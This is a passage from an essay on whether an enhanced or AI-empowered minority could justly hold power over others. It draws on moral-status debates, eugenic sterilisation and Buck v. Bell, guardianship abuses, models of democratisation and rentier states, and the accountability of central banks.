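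Estlund combines the two views of competence in his test for paternalism, considering both whether one person's competence is low enough and whether the other would do enough better. If both conditions are necessary, a huge advantage isn't sufficient by itself. He leaves open how low counts as low enough.

A fixed line therefore seems defensible for most personal decisions. For very complicated ones, a liberal can defend a right to explanation and help, but can't promise that every normal adult will always be able to decide alone. Gentzel's reply also covers only restrictions for people's own good. Someone who thinks the enhanced matter more could still restrict others to benefit the enhanced.

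### Whether some people could count for more

A being's moral status is how much its interests and rights count for their own sake. Most people think a dog has some moral status and a person has more. They also think all people have the same status, even though some people reason much better than others.

Buchanan explains this by treating personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable has the full moral status of a person. On this view, reasoning better than the threshold requires doesn't raise that status, so the enhanced would have no more of it than anyone else.

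The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, he distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes moral status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones could. A weak threshold works like class placement at a Spanish school, where students with quite different abilities share the intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Human equality is compatible with either kind of threshold, because everyone alive today might have the same moral status despite differences in ability.

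Agar then argues that a higher class probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more. Given those three levels, and no known limit to how far reasoning could improve, he thinks it would be surprising if there were no fourth. He calls the beings at that level post-persons. Ordinary people can't describe what would put post-persons there, but he thinks that is to be expected, because if the difference is a way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it would already have it.

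Three levels are not much evidence, and each step between them added a new kind of ability. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and people can also justify what they do. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks Buchanan is probably right that improving our existing abilities wouldn't be enough. But in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he suggests that combined improvements could produce a new ability, such as directly experiencing other people's mental states while also reflecting on them from one's own point of view. That ability might matter to morality as reasoning does now.

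Higher status need not mean complete power over others. Suppose it is wrong to kill one innocent person unless doing so saves about a thousand others. McMahan finds it plausible that saving nine hundred more-than-human beings could justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one more-than-human being might be justified only if it saved two thousand ordinary people. These thresholds matter only in a catastrophe, so ordinary people would notice little difference most of the time.

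Agar expects a much bigger difference. Besides emergencies, he considers what he calls supreme opportunities, where sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. People don't allow lethal medical experiments on other people, even for a valuable new treatment, but they do allow them on monkeys. The reason may be that people can reason, in which case it would be wrong for post-persons to experiment on us too. Or it may be that people have the highest status, in which case we would lose that protection once post-persons existed. Agar thinks the way people treat animals supports the second explanation. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because they might be justified in sacrificing us.

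Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, questions the comparison between how people treat animals and how post-persons would treat us. Agar assumes that post-persons would only do what is morally justified, but people often mistreat animals. To learn how such post-persons would treat us, we would need to know how monkeys would fare if people never wronged them. Perhaps people would then owe the monkeys a lot in return for experimenting on them. Douglas adds that post-persons might have such good lives that creating them would be right even if everyone else lost out. This possible defence of creating them won't reassure the people who lose out.

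David DeGrazia, another American philosopher, thinks that Buchanan's threshold protects ordinary people less than it seems to. He imagines post-persons in 2145 who are almost always impartial and hardly ever give in to temptation. They might regard us as unreliable moral agents, much as we regard a well-trained dog, which is accountable for a few things but not many. If being better moral agents gives us a higher status than dogs, it is hard to explain why it wouldn't also give post-persons a higher status than us. Buchanan replies that a being either can respond to reasons or can't, and that responding to them better isn't the same kind of difference as being able to respond at all.

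DeGrazia tentatively prefers a view without levels of moral status. On this view, every being that can feel has the same status, and we treat beings differently because their interests differ. Saving a person before a dog can be right because the person has more to lose. But Douglas points out that enhanced people might have more to lose than ordinary people, so they could still come first for medical care or political influence even if they had no higher status.

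The philosopher Michael Hauskeller doubts that radical enhancement would raise anyone's moral status. He treats status mainly as shorthand for abilities that seem morally relevant. A rock has none because nothing we do can affect it. On this view, we should ask what an action does to the being it affects. A lethal experiment would be no less bad for the person it killed just because someone else was brilliant.

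Gray even argues that enhanced people would have a lower moral status than everyone else. Gray thinks moral status depends on vulnerability, and enhanced people might become less vulnerable by learning to control their moods and reduce their pain. The argument seems doubtful, since a person who feels little pain has as much right to life as anyone. But it is a useful reminder that more capable people don't obviously deserve more.

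Buchanan's view seems the most reasonable for any enhancement likely to happen soon. McMahan describes beings who exceed us by more than we exceed the cleverest animals. A gain of seven IQ points is far smaller, and owning a powerful AI doesn't change the owner's own mental abilities at all. If such beings existed, it would be hard to rule out that they mattered more morally than we do.

### What the enhanced might believe

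Agar asks what post-persons would be justified in doing, and he assumes an orderly society in which they do only that. But an enhanced minority that wrongly believed it had a higher moral status could do a great deal of harm by acting on that belief.

Agar thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, including about moral status. He compares this to a mediocre mathematics student believing a better mathematician. But mathematicians seldom gain anything when a student accepts that 0.99 recurring equals 1, whereas enhanced people would gain a lot if everyone else accepted a lower moral status. They could be biased even if they were sincere.

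Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an enhanced group really does have a higher status. If it does, its members will certainly say so. If it doesn't, suppose there is still a 50% chance that they will say so, because they like the idea. The probability that they are right, given that they say it, is then:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

Their claim should make us take the idea a bit more seriously, but the idea would probably still be false. The claim would be much stronger evidence if they had something to lose by making it.

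McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that all humans are equal, that no one could rank above them and that all animals rank below them. He may be right to be suspicious of a view that suits ordinary people so well, but the same suspicion applies to an enhanced group that concludes there is a new moral threshold just below its own members.

People can treat others badly without believing that their own status is higher. Mill thought that British officials could rule Indians for their own good, and a guardian may honestly think that a ward is better off not knowing where the money goes. The treatment of people judged incompetent is a good test of Wikler's analogy because it shows what happened when people who considered themselves more able had legal power over people they considered less able.

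### Carrie Buck's day in court

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise inmates they considered "feebleminded". Officials used this vague label for people they thought unintelligent, and often for unmarried mothers. The superintendent of one institution wanted a case to test the law and chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her.

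The experts made a confident case for sterilizing Carrie Buck. Examiners gave her a mental age of nine. Harry Laughlin, a well-known eugenicist, gave evidence about her heredity without meeting her. A social worker said Buck's baby, who was less than eight months old, didn't look quite normal.

Buck had a hearing, a lawyer and a series of appeals, so there was a forum that could question and stop the institution. But the historian Paul Lombardo found that her lawyer had been on the institution's board and was a friend of the opposing lawyer. Her lawyer called no witnesses for her. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled against her by eight votes to one in Buck v. Bell. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," meaning Buck, her mother and her baby. The institution sterilised her that October. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school, and died of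 an illness at eight.

Holmes argued that a country that could ask its best citizens to die for it could ask for a smaller sacrifice from people he thought weakened it. He relied less on what was good for Buck, so his reasoning is much closer to Agar's supreme opportunities than to guardianship. Virginia had locked Buck up partly because it said she needed care, and then used its power over her for what it believed was everyone else's benefit.

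More than thirty American states passed sterilisation laws during the twentieth century, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California. Many of the people responsible thought they were following the best science of their time. Their intelligence tests should have worried them, because the average white army recruit tested in the First World War scored a mental age of about thirteen, barely above the range psychologists labelled "moron".

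The plan also made little sense on its supporters' own assumptions. Many of them thought that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness, so that a person needed two copies to be affected. If one person in a hundred is affected, the gene's frequency q is √0.01, or 0.1. Most copies are then in healthy people who carry only one, and sterilising affected people does nothing about those. If no affected person ever has children, the frequency after n generations is:

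qₙ = q₀ ÷ (1 + n × q₀)

To reduce the proportion affected to one in a thousand, q has to fall to √0.001, or about 0.032. That takes about 22 generations, or more than five hundred years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before the ruling against Buck. In reality, no such single gene exists.

Bognar argues that past eugenics was wrong because it denied people civil liberties and reproductive freedom, not because of its genetics. If that is right, an enhanced group could get all the science right and still do the same wrong. A defender of Wikler could say that the eugenicists were ordinary people making ordinary mistakes, and that enhanced people would have noticed the problem with the genetics. They probably would have, but knowing more genetics wouldn't have given Buck an honest lawyer or made Holmes's bargain fair.

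Sterilisation ended slowly, and the Supreme Court has never formally overruled Buck v. Bell. In Oklahoma, prisoners raised money to fight a law that let the state sterilise repeat offenders. The law covered a man who had stolen chickens but exempted embezzlers, and in 1942 the Supreme Court struck it down as unequal treatment. Catholic campaigners helped defeat sterilisation bills in several other states. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association rejected much of the scientific case for sterilisation, but states went on sterilising people for decades.

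In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were fourteen and twelve. Their mother couldn't read and had signed the form with an X, thinking it was for contraceptive injections. The family sued with help from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and the case led to strict federal rules on consent. Virginia repealed its sterilisation law in 1974.

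### Guardians and their wards

Guardianship is a fairer test of Wikler's argument than sterilisation, because its purpose is to help the ward. In the United States, a court can give a guardian, who may be a relative or a paid professional, the power to make some or all of an adult's decisions. By one common estimate, about 1.3 million American adults have guardians. Many of them have severe dementia or brain injuries and need someone to pay their bills and consent to their treatment.

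Wards are badly placed to complain about their guardians. The guardian may control their money, mail and visitors, and a judge may treat a complaint as a symptom of the ward's condition. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and theft by guardians over twenty years. In twenty closed cases it examined, it found that guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 wards. Its investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states using fake identities, one with a dead person's Social Security number, and all four states accepted them.

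Investigators picked those twenty cases for being bad, so they can't be used to estimate how common abuse is, but they do show how little some courts checked. In 2013 a professional guardian named April Parks arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple in Las Vegas, and told them they had to leave. A court had made her their guardian at a hearing they knew nothing about. She moved them into assisted living and disposed of many of their belongings. Their daughter complained for years, other families came forward, and journalists took up the story. Parks went to prison in 2019 for exploiting her wards.

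The singer Britney Spears was under a conservatorship, California's name for this arrangement, from 2008 to 2021. In those years she released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas, while her father and others controlled her money and much of her life. In 2021 she told the court that she wanted another child but that the people in charge wouldn't let her have her contraceptive device removed. Her case suggests that a finding of incompetence can stay in place despite much evidence against it, especially when others earn money from the arrangement.

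This is a serious problem for Wikler's analogy. He asks whether superior people could be justified in looking after inferior ones, and guardianship is plainly justified for someone with advanced dementia. But even in such cases, where the difference in ability is real and the purpose is kind, guardians have robbed their wards when nobody was checking. An enhanced minority would presumably be harder to check than a professional guardian in Las Vegas. Even an honest guardian dominates the ward in Pettit's sense.

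### From deciding for people to helping them decide

Disabled people have long argued that their difficulties often come from how others arrange the world. A man in a wheelchair who can't get up the steps to a building can get in if it has a ramp. The same reasoning applies to decisions. Someone who can't read a tenancy agreement may understand it when a friend goes through it with pictures.

The United Nations included this idea in its 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the treaty went further and said that countries should replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help.

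The case of Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down's syndrome, shows the difference. She wanted to live with two friends who employed her in their shop, but her temporary guardians had put her in a group home. In 2013 a judge let her live with the friends. He made them her guardians for only one year and told them to use the time to help her make her own decisions. Several countries have since moved their laws toward this kind of support. Peru removed guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018, and a law that took effect in 2023 ended Ireland's system of adult wardship, which dated from 1871.

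Supported decision-making doesn't work in every case. Someone in a coma can't decide anything, even with help. The UN committee says others should then follow their best interpretation of what the person would want. That is better than ignoring the person's wishes, but somebody else is still deciding. Canada, Australia and Norway said when they joined the treaty that they would keep substitute decision-making in some circumstances. There is little good evidence yet on how well supported decisions turn out.

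Supporters can also manipulate the person they are helping, by leaving out an option or making one sound frightening, so Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. A pensioner who needed help with the insiders' scheme would need an adviser who understood the scheme and didn't work for the insiders.

Wikler reasons that because societies restrict people who can't cope, an enhanced society could restrict us. The disability movement replies that societies have restricted far too many people and should have helped them instead. Article 12 supports the reverse argument. Anyone who hopes the enhanced would explain things to us and let us choose has a strong reason to want the same for people with intellectual disabilities now.

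### Who forced the changes

The people in charge seldom started these reforms.

| Reform | Who pushed for it | Allies with power |
|---|---|---|
| End of Oklahoma's sterilisation law for repeat offenders, 1942 | Prisoners | Lawyers and the Supreme Court |
| Federal rules on consent to sterilisation, 1970s | The Relf family and other women | Civil rights lawyers and a federal judge |
| Right to a lawyer in Nevada guardianship cases, 2017 | Families of wards | Journalists, judges and state legislators |
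| Votes for Germans under full guardianship, 2019 | Eight people barred from voting | Disability charities and the Constitutional Court |
| Article 12, 2006 | Disabled people's organisations | Mexico, which proposed the treaty, and other governments |

The people affected, or their families, did much of the work in every case. Disabled activists took part in the negotiations over the UN treaty under the slogan "Nothing about us without us". But none of them won without help from people who already had power, and even that help wasn't always enough. In 2012 Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate disabled by a war wound, came to the US Senate in a wheelchair to support the treaty. Senators voted 61 to 38 in favour, short of the two-thirds needed, and the United States still hasn't ratified it.

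Germany had barred about 80,000 people from voting because they were under full guardianship. They couldn't vote against the politicians who kept that rule, so they needed a court to change it.

The unenhanced would start from a much better position than any of these groups. They would be the majority, they would have votes unless someone took them away, and they could organise without a guardian's permission.

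But the allies in the table were about as able as the officials they were fighting, an advantage that the allies of the unenhanced might lack. The Relfs' lawyers could read a consent form and see what was wrong with it, and a reporter in Las Vegas could compare a guardian's invoices with her hours. A pensioner's lawyer might read page 31,000 of the insiders' scheme and have no idea whether the scheme was fair. The pensioner could have the sympathy of a judge, a newspaper and most of parliament and still not know what to ask for, unless some of the enhanced took the pensioner's side or the lawyer had an AI as good as theirs.

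## The view that accountability lasts only while elites need other people

Wards and disabled people won their reforms with the help of judges, journalists and legislators who mostly didn't need anything from them. Many economists and political scientists doubt that a whole society could rely on such help. They think rulers answer to the public mainly because they need its labour, taxes, soldiers and consent. If these scholars are right, the three hundred insiders will listen to other people while they need them, and may stop soon afterwards.

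### What the public supplies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two things that keep a state working for its people. One is deliberate action, such as voting, and the other is the state's dependence on them. A government that wants a productive economy needs people who can read, so it builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to give soldiers' families some rights. Tax collection is also much cheaper when most people pay willingly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because every state so far has depended on its people.

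Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces were ready to stop them but held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### When a revolt is a credible threat

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned this idea into a model. Their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* sets out its simplest form, in which a rich elite controls the government and a poorer majority has no vote. The majority can revolt, but the fighting destroys part of the economy, and the majority divides up what is left.

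Suppose a country earns £100 billion a year, of which the elite gets £60 billion and everyone else £40 billion. If a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy, the rebels could share the remaining £60 billion, so revolting pays. If it would destroy 80%, they would get only £20 billion and do better to stay at home. In general, when the elite's share of income is θ and a revolt destroys a fraction μ of output, the majority gains if:

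1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

The elite loses everything in a revolt, so it will pay the majority to prevent one. In the first case, it could hand over £20 billion a year, enough that the majority would gain nothing by revolting, and keep £40 billion. The majority still gets 50% more than before, even though it has no formal power.

A revolt may benefit a group even if no single member benefits from joining it. Someone who stays at home while others fight gets the benefits of the new society without the risk of being shot. A desperately poor population can therefore fail to revolt even when it would gain a great deal from doing so. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for setting this problem aside and concentrating on inequality.

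Acemoglu and Robinson say in their book that successful movements solve the problem by rewarding those who take part. In Vietnam, the communists gave land to peasants who cooperated, although communist doctrine favoured collective farms. But such movements are hard to keep going, so the threat usually comes and goes.

### Why a vote is worth more than a promise

The elite's promises are hard to believe because it might offer £30 billion a year while crowds fill the streets, then stop paying once they go home. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites gave people the vote to solve this problem. A majority that can set taxes itself doesn't have to trust the elite to keep paying.

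To see how this works, suppose the elite can afford to raise the majority's income from £40 billion to £70 billion, but will do so only in years when a revolt is possible. A revolt would give the majority £60 billion a year for good. If people value each year at 90% of the one before, the current year makes up a tenth of the total value and all later years make up the rest. With a 20% chance of a revolt being possible in any later year, the promise is worth:

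0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40) = £48.4 billion a year

| Chance that a revolt is possible in a later year | Value of the promise | Value of a revolt | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £48.4 billion | £60 billion | £70 billion |
| 80% | £64.6 billion | £60 billion | £70 billion |

In the first row, the promise of payments isn't enough to prevent a revolt, but the vote is. In the second, the majority can threaten the elite often enough to expect the payments to continue, so the elite can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

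The vote works as a guarantee only if it is hard to take back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) recounts that universal male suffrage took effect in Argentina in 1912, and that coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that very unequal countries are most likely to move in and out of democracy like this, because a poor majority votes for high taxes, which gives the rich more to gain from a coup.

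### How well the model fits history

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first Reform Act, told Parliament in 1831 that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had spread through the countryside the year before. The next big extension of the vote, in 1867, followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after its army collapsed and revolution broke out. Sweden's conservatives gave way on suffrage in 1918, when they could see what was happening in Germany and Russia.

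Grey's words are weaker evidence than they look, because he was trying to persuade a parliament of landowners and had good reason to frighten them. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, provides better evidence. It finds that places close to the riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

Later events also fit the model fairly well. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War accounts for some of that. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. But later research on many countries by Acemoglu, Naidu, Robinson and colleagues found that democracy has no consistent effect on inequality. The vote therefore seems to have been a less reliable guarantee of redistribution than the model assumes.

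Britain's gradual extension of the vote also fits the simple model poorly. In that model, giving the vote to only part of the majority achieves nothing, since the poor still can't outvote the rich. Yet the 1832 act left some 23 million people without a vote and only about 800,000 with one. Acemoglu and Robinson say they could account for this by adding a middle class. They probably could, but each added group makes the model compatible with more histories and so harder to test.

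Others think parties extended the vote to win elections. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a bill more radical than the Liberal one he had helped defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that he lost the 1868 election, as he could have expected. His act raised the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where his party was strong.

Acemoglu and Robinson concede more about women's suffrage, which they attribute mostly to changing values. The suffragettes bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they ever threatened a revolution. They add that women's suffrage moved little money from rich to poor, so elites had less reason to resist it. Even so, it gave the vote to half of all adults. Unrest very likely hastened reform for poor men in several countries, but it doesn't follow that elites share power only when they are afraid.

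### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without needing many of their people to work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their income comes from rents on a resource such as oil. A state funded by income tax earns more if its people are healthy and educated, but one funded by oil needs only enough workers to extract and export it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that powerful AI will put many more governments, and companies, in the position of rentier states.

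People in countries with similar resource wealth can fare very differently. The Intelligence Curse, drawing on work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and both had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

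Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a serious rebellion in the south. The two countries therefore support the view that leverage matters, but they also show that people can have leverage without being needed as workers. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would last in a country with advanced AI, because the government could spot rebels early and use cheap armed drones against them.

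Norway did better than either without any threat of revolt. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that countries in that position generally stayed democratic, while most others became less democratic.

Oil also may not be the cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their resource income rose. Many oil states may have been badly governed before they had oil income. Oil states also still need soldiers, foreign engineers and customers abroad, so they don't show how a government would behave if it hardly needed anyone.

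### How much leverage people have now

Even in a rich democracy where most adults work, it isn't clear how much ordinary people's wishes affect policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy and checked which changes happened within four years. They compared the views of middle-income Americans with those of the richest tenth or so, and with the positions of powerful interest groups.

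Middle-income people's views predicted policy quite well when considered alone. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income views fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the same scale, the effect was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. A policy change happened about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did.

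The two income groups mostly want the same things, which weakens newspapers' claims that this result proved America was an oligarchy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference of about eleven proposals that could easily be chance. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that Gilens and Page's method can miss real influence when two groups' opinions are this similar.

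Gilens replied that counting majorities hides how strongly the groups differ. He found that when their levels of support were more than ten points apart, policy followed the preferences of the affluent and not those of the middle. The data also provide little evidence about the very rich, since a household could reach the 90th percentile on about $146,000 a year.

The critics' figures make it hard to believe that middle-income Americans have no influence, but Gilens and Page may still be right that the affluent have more. If so, much of what middle-income people get depends on richer people wanting it too. An enhanced minority might agree with them less often than today's affluent do, especially if it resembled the business students who accepted more inequality than the public did. All these data also come from a time when employers and the government still needed most people to work.

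### When AI does the work

Drago and Laine call the loss of elites' need for other people the intelligence curse. Once AI can do people's jobs better and more cheaply, they argue, powerful states and companies will have no incentive to invest in people. To the common objection that people will still want humans in some jobs, they reply that parents may always prefer a human teacher, but the state has less reason to pay for schools if the pupils will never earn a taxable wage. Some oil states are now developing other industries because their oil will run out. A government living on AI wouldn't have that reason, since AI doesn't run out.

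Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to take power. A company uses more AI because its competitors do, and a government automates its army because its rivals have. As firms grow richer from AI, they can lobby for rules that help them automate more, which makes them richer still. People might still live comfortably, and even vote, while having less and less influence over what happens. In the worst case, they couldn't afford land or energy because AI businesses could pay more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption, though so far it has.

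Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that people in general will lose influence to AI systems, whereas an enhanced minority would keep its influence. Acemoglu and Robinson were writing about nineteenth-century landowners, who were no cleverer than the people they kept from voting. Both arguments therefore apply to the three hundred insiders only by analogy, and how well the analogy holds depends on how the minority got its advantage.

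Greater intelligence alone does not stop people from needing others. If embryo selection produced a generation of brilliant lawyers and engineers, they would still need bus drivers and nurses. They would probably earn more and win more arguments, but a strike would hurt them as much as it hurts rich people now. A group whose AI can replace other people's work would not depend on them in this way.

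| What the public supplies | If the minority is abler but needs others | If the minority's AI replaces others |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | A strike closes the hospitals | Machines keep working |
| Taxes | Wages pay for the state | A few AI companies pay for it |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders | Machines obey whoever controls them |
| Local knowledge | Managers have to ask their staff | AI collects it centrally |

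Most real cases would fall between the two columns. AI is further ahead at office work than at physical work, so electricians may keep their leverage longer than accountants. But if the insiders needed only a few thousand technicians, they could pay those technicians very well and ignore everyone else.

The table's last row comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge stays in the heads of local people, such as a shopkeeper who knows what the neighbours like to buy. That knowledge also gives the shopkeeper some power, because head office can't run the shop well without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI reduces that power by recording what local people know and letting head office process far more of it.

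In their model, central ownership is sure to produce more value if coordination multiplies the value of each manager's effort by more than:

(N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of branches, K is the number that head office can keep track of, and α is the value of a manager's effort alone as a fraction of its value when working with head office. For a company with 100 branches and an α of one fifth, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4 if head office can keep track of only 50 branches. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, 1.2 is enough.

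Firms have been moving this way since long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons the trend might stop. Rare situations may still need human judgement, the law may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge. Their model is about what is efficient for firms, but they also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

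### Whether the unenhanced could still revolt

AI affects the threat of revolt in two opposite ways. If the insiders and people like them took 95% of national income, everyone else would have much more to gain from a revolt. But the simple model assumes that revolts always succeed, and AI could make them far less likely to succeed.

Suppose that a revolt destroys 40% of the economy, as before, and that rebels who fail end up with nothing. When the elite has 60% of income, rebels risk £40 billion to win £60 billion, so they need at least a 67% chance of success. When it has 95%, they risk only £5 billion, and a chance of about 8% is enough. But if automated police reduced the chance to 1%, the revolt would be worth £0.6 billion on average, less than the £5 billion at risk, and the threat would be empty again. Rebels might also find that they couldn't run the data centres they had captured,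 which would leave little to share.

Who controls the police and the army may therefore matter more than how rich the minority becomes. The three hundred insiders would control neither at first, so they would depend on the state to protect their buildings and enforce their contracts. Parliament could threaten to withdraw that protection, but the threat would be weaker if the company paid half the country's taxes or if the army depended on the company's AI.

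Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could threaten liberty by making the state either too strong or too weak. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's later idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AI could let the state watch everyone and punish every small offence, or it could make companies and private groups so capable that the state can't govern them. An enhanced minority could take over a powerful state or become too powerful for a weak one to control.

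### Reasons the leverage might last

An enhanced minority may not stay united. If two AI companies compete for control of government policy, each has a reason to look for allies, and the unenhanced have many votes. Disraeli extended the franchise partly because the Liberals might otherwise have passed a reform on their own terms, though he may not have gained by it. Such competition could protect ordinary people as long as elections decide who governs. If the rivals settled their dispute in some other way, such as by having their AIs try to disable each other, they would need voters much less.

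Wide access to AI could also help. Bullock and colleagues note that factories made mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress, and that the internet did something similar. A good AI system might help pensioners find one another, agree on what they want and understand the scheme well enough to oppose it. But it wouldn't make the insiders need pensioners, because if everyone has an AI that can do an accountant's job, nobody has to hire an accountant. Spreading access would therefore do more to help people use the power they have than to replace the power they lose as workers.

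The strongest reply is that norms and laws can outlast the conditions that produced them. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work or serve in the army, and many pay little tax, yet rich democracies treat them well. They vote in large numbers, younger people love some of them and expect to become pensioners too, and the law entitles them to their money. Norway's government has shared its oil wealth for decades, and women kept the vote in Britain although nobody feared a revolution by women.

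Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections have always existed in societies where the state needed most people. Even if pensioners couldn't strike, their children could, and the officials who pay out pensions are people with parents. If the state no longer needed any of them, it would lose much less by taking rights away. Argentina's coups show that powerful people sometimes take back the vote when they have a reason and the means.

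But somebody would still have to want to take those rights away, and feeding and housing people might cost a very rich minority almost nothing. If AI made the economy ten times larger, pensions at today's rates would take 0.8% of national income instead of, say, 8%. A minority with even a little goodwill might go on paying them indefinitely. Pensioners would then have a decent income, but they would depend on that goodwill and have no way to insist on being paid.

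## What the record of central banks shows about accountable experts

Democracies already have a way to give experts power without relying on their goodwill. A legislature delegates power for one purpose, publishes a mandate that sets out the goal and the limits, and keeps the right to take the power back. On this view, experts can hold substantial power without ruling over anyone, and the three hundred could even run the pension system on those terms.

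Central banks are the best-known test of whether experts can be kept accountable to the public. The nine unelected members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set an interest rate that affects what millions of people pay for their mortgages.

### Why governments struggle to promise low inflation

The main economic argument for this arrangement is that politicians find it hard to keep a promise about inflation, not that central bankers are cleverer than politicians. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the idea in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983.

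Suppose unions and employers agree on wages for the coming year and expect prices to stay the same. If the government then lets prices rise, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Output therefore rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above normal = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here a measures how strongly output responds. The government dislikes inflation, but it also wants output to be k per cent above normal, perhaps because an election is near. We can write its dissatisfaction as a loss, where w is the weight it puts on output:

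loss = inflation² + w × (output above normal − k)²

Let a = 1, k = 4 and w = 0.5. The argument then takes three steps.

1. The government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. Keeping the promise gives a loss of 0.5 × 4² = 8. Breaking it with inflation of 1.3% cuts the loss to about 5.3, so the government breaks it.
2. Unions notice. Next year they expect 1.3% and ask for higher wages to match. The government now needs even more inflation to surprise anyone, and its best choice is about 1.8%.
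3. This continues until a little more inflation would cost the government as much as the extra output is worth to it. That happens when inflation = w × a × k, which is 2%.

At 2%, everyone expects the inflation they get, so output is back to normal. The loss is 2² + 8 = 12, compared with 8 if the government had been able to keep its promise. Economists call this inflation, which brings no extra output, the inflation bias.

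Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), objected that real central bankers don't try to push output above normal, which would make k zero and remove the bias. He was probably right about his colleagues, but a politician six months from an election may well have a k above zero, which is a reason to give control of monetary policy to central bankers like him.

### A banker who disagrees with the public

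In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. If the banker gives output a weight of 0.1 instead of the public's 0.5, inflation is 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4%. The loss, still measured with the public's weight, falls from 12 to 0.4² + 8, or about 8.2, so the public gains by choosing someone who doesn't share its preferences.

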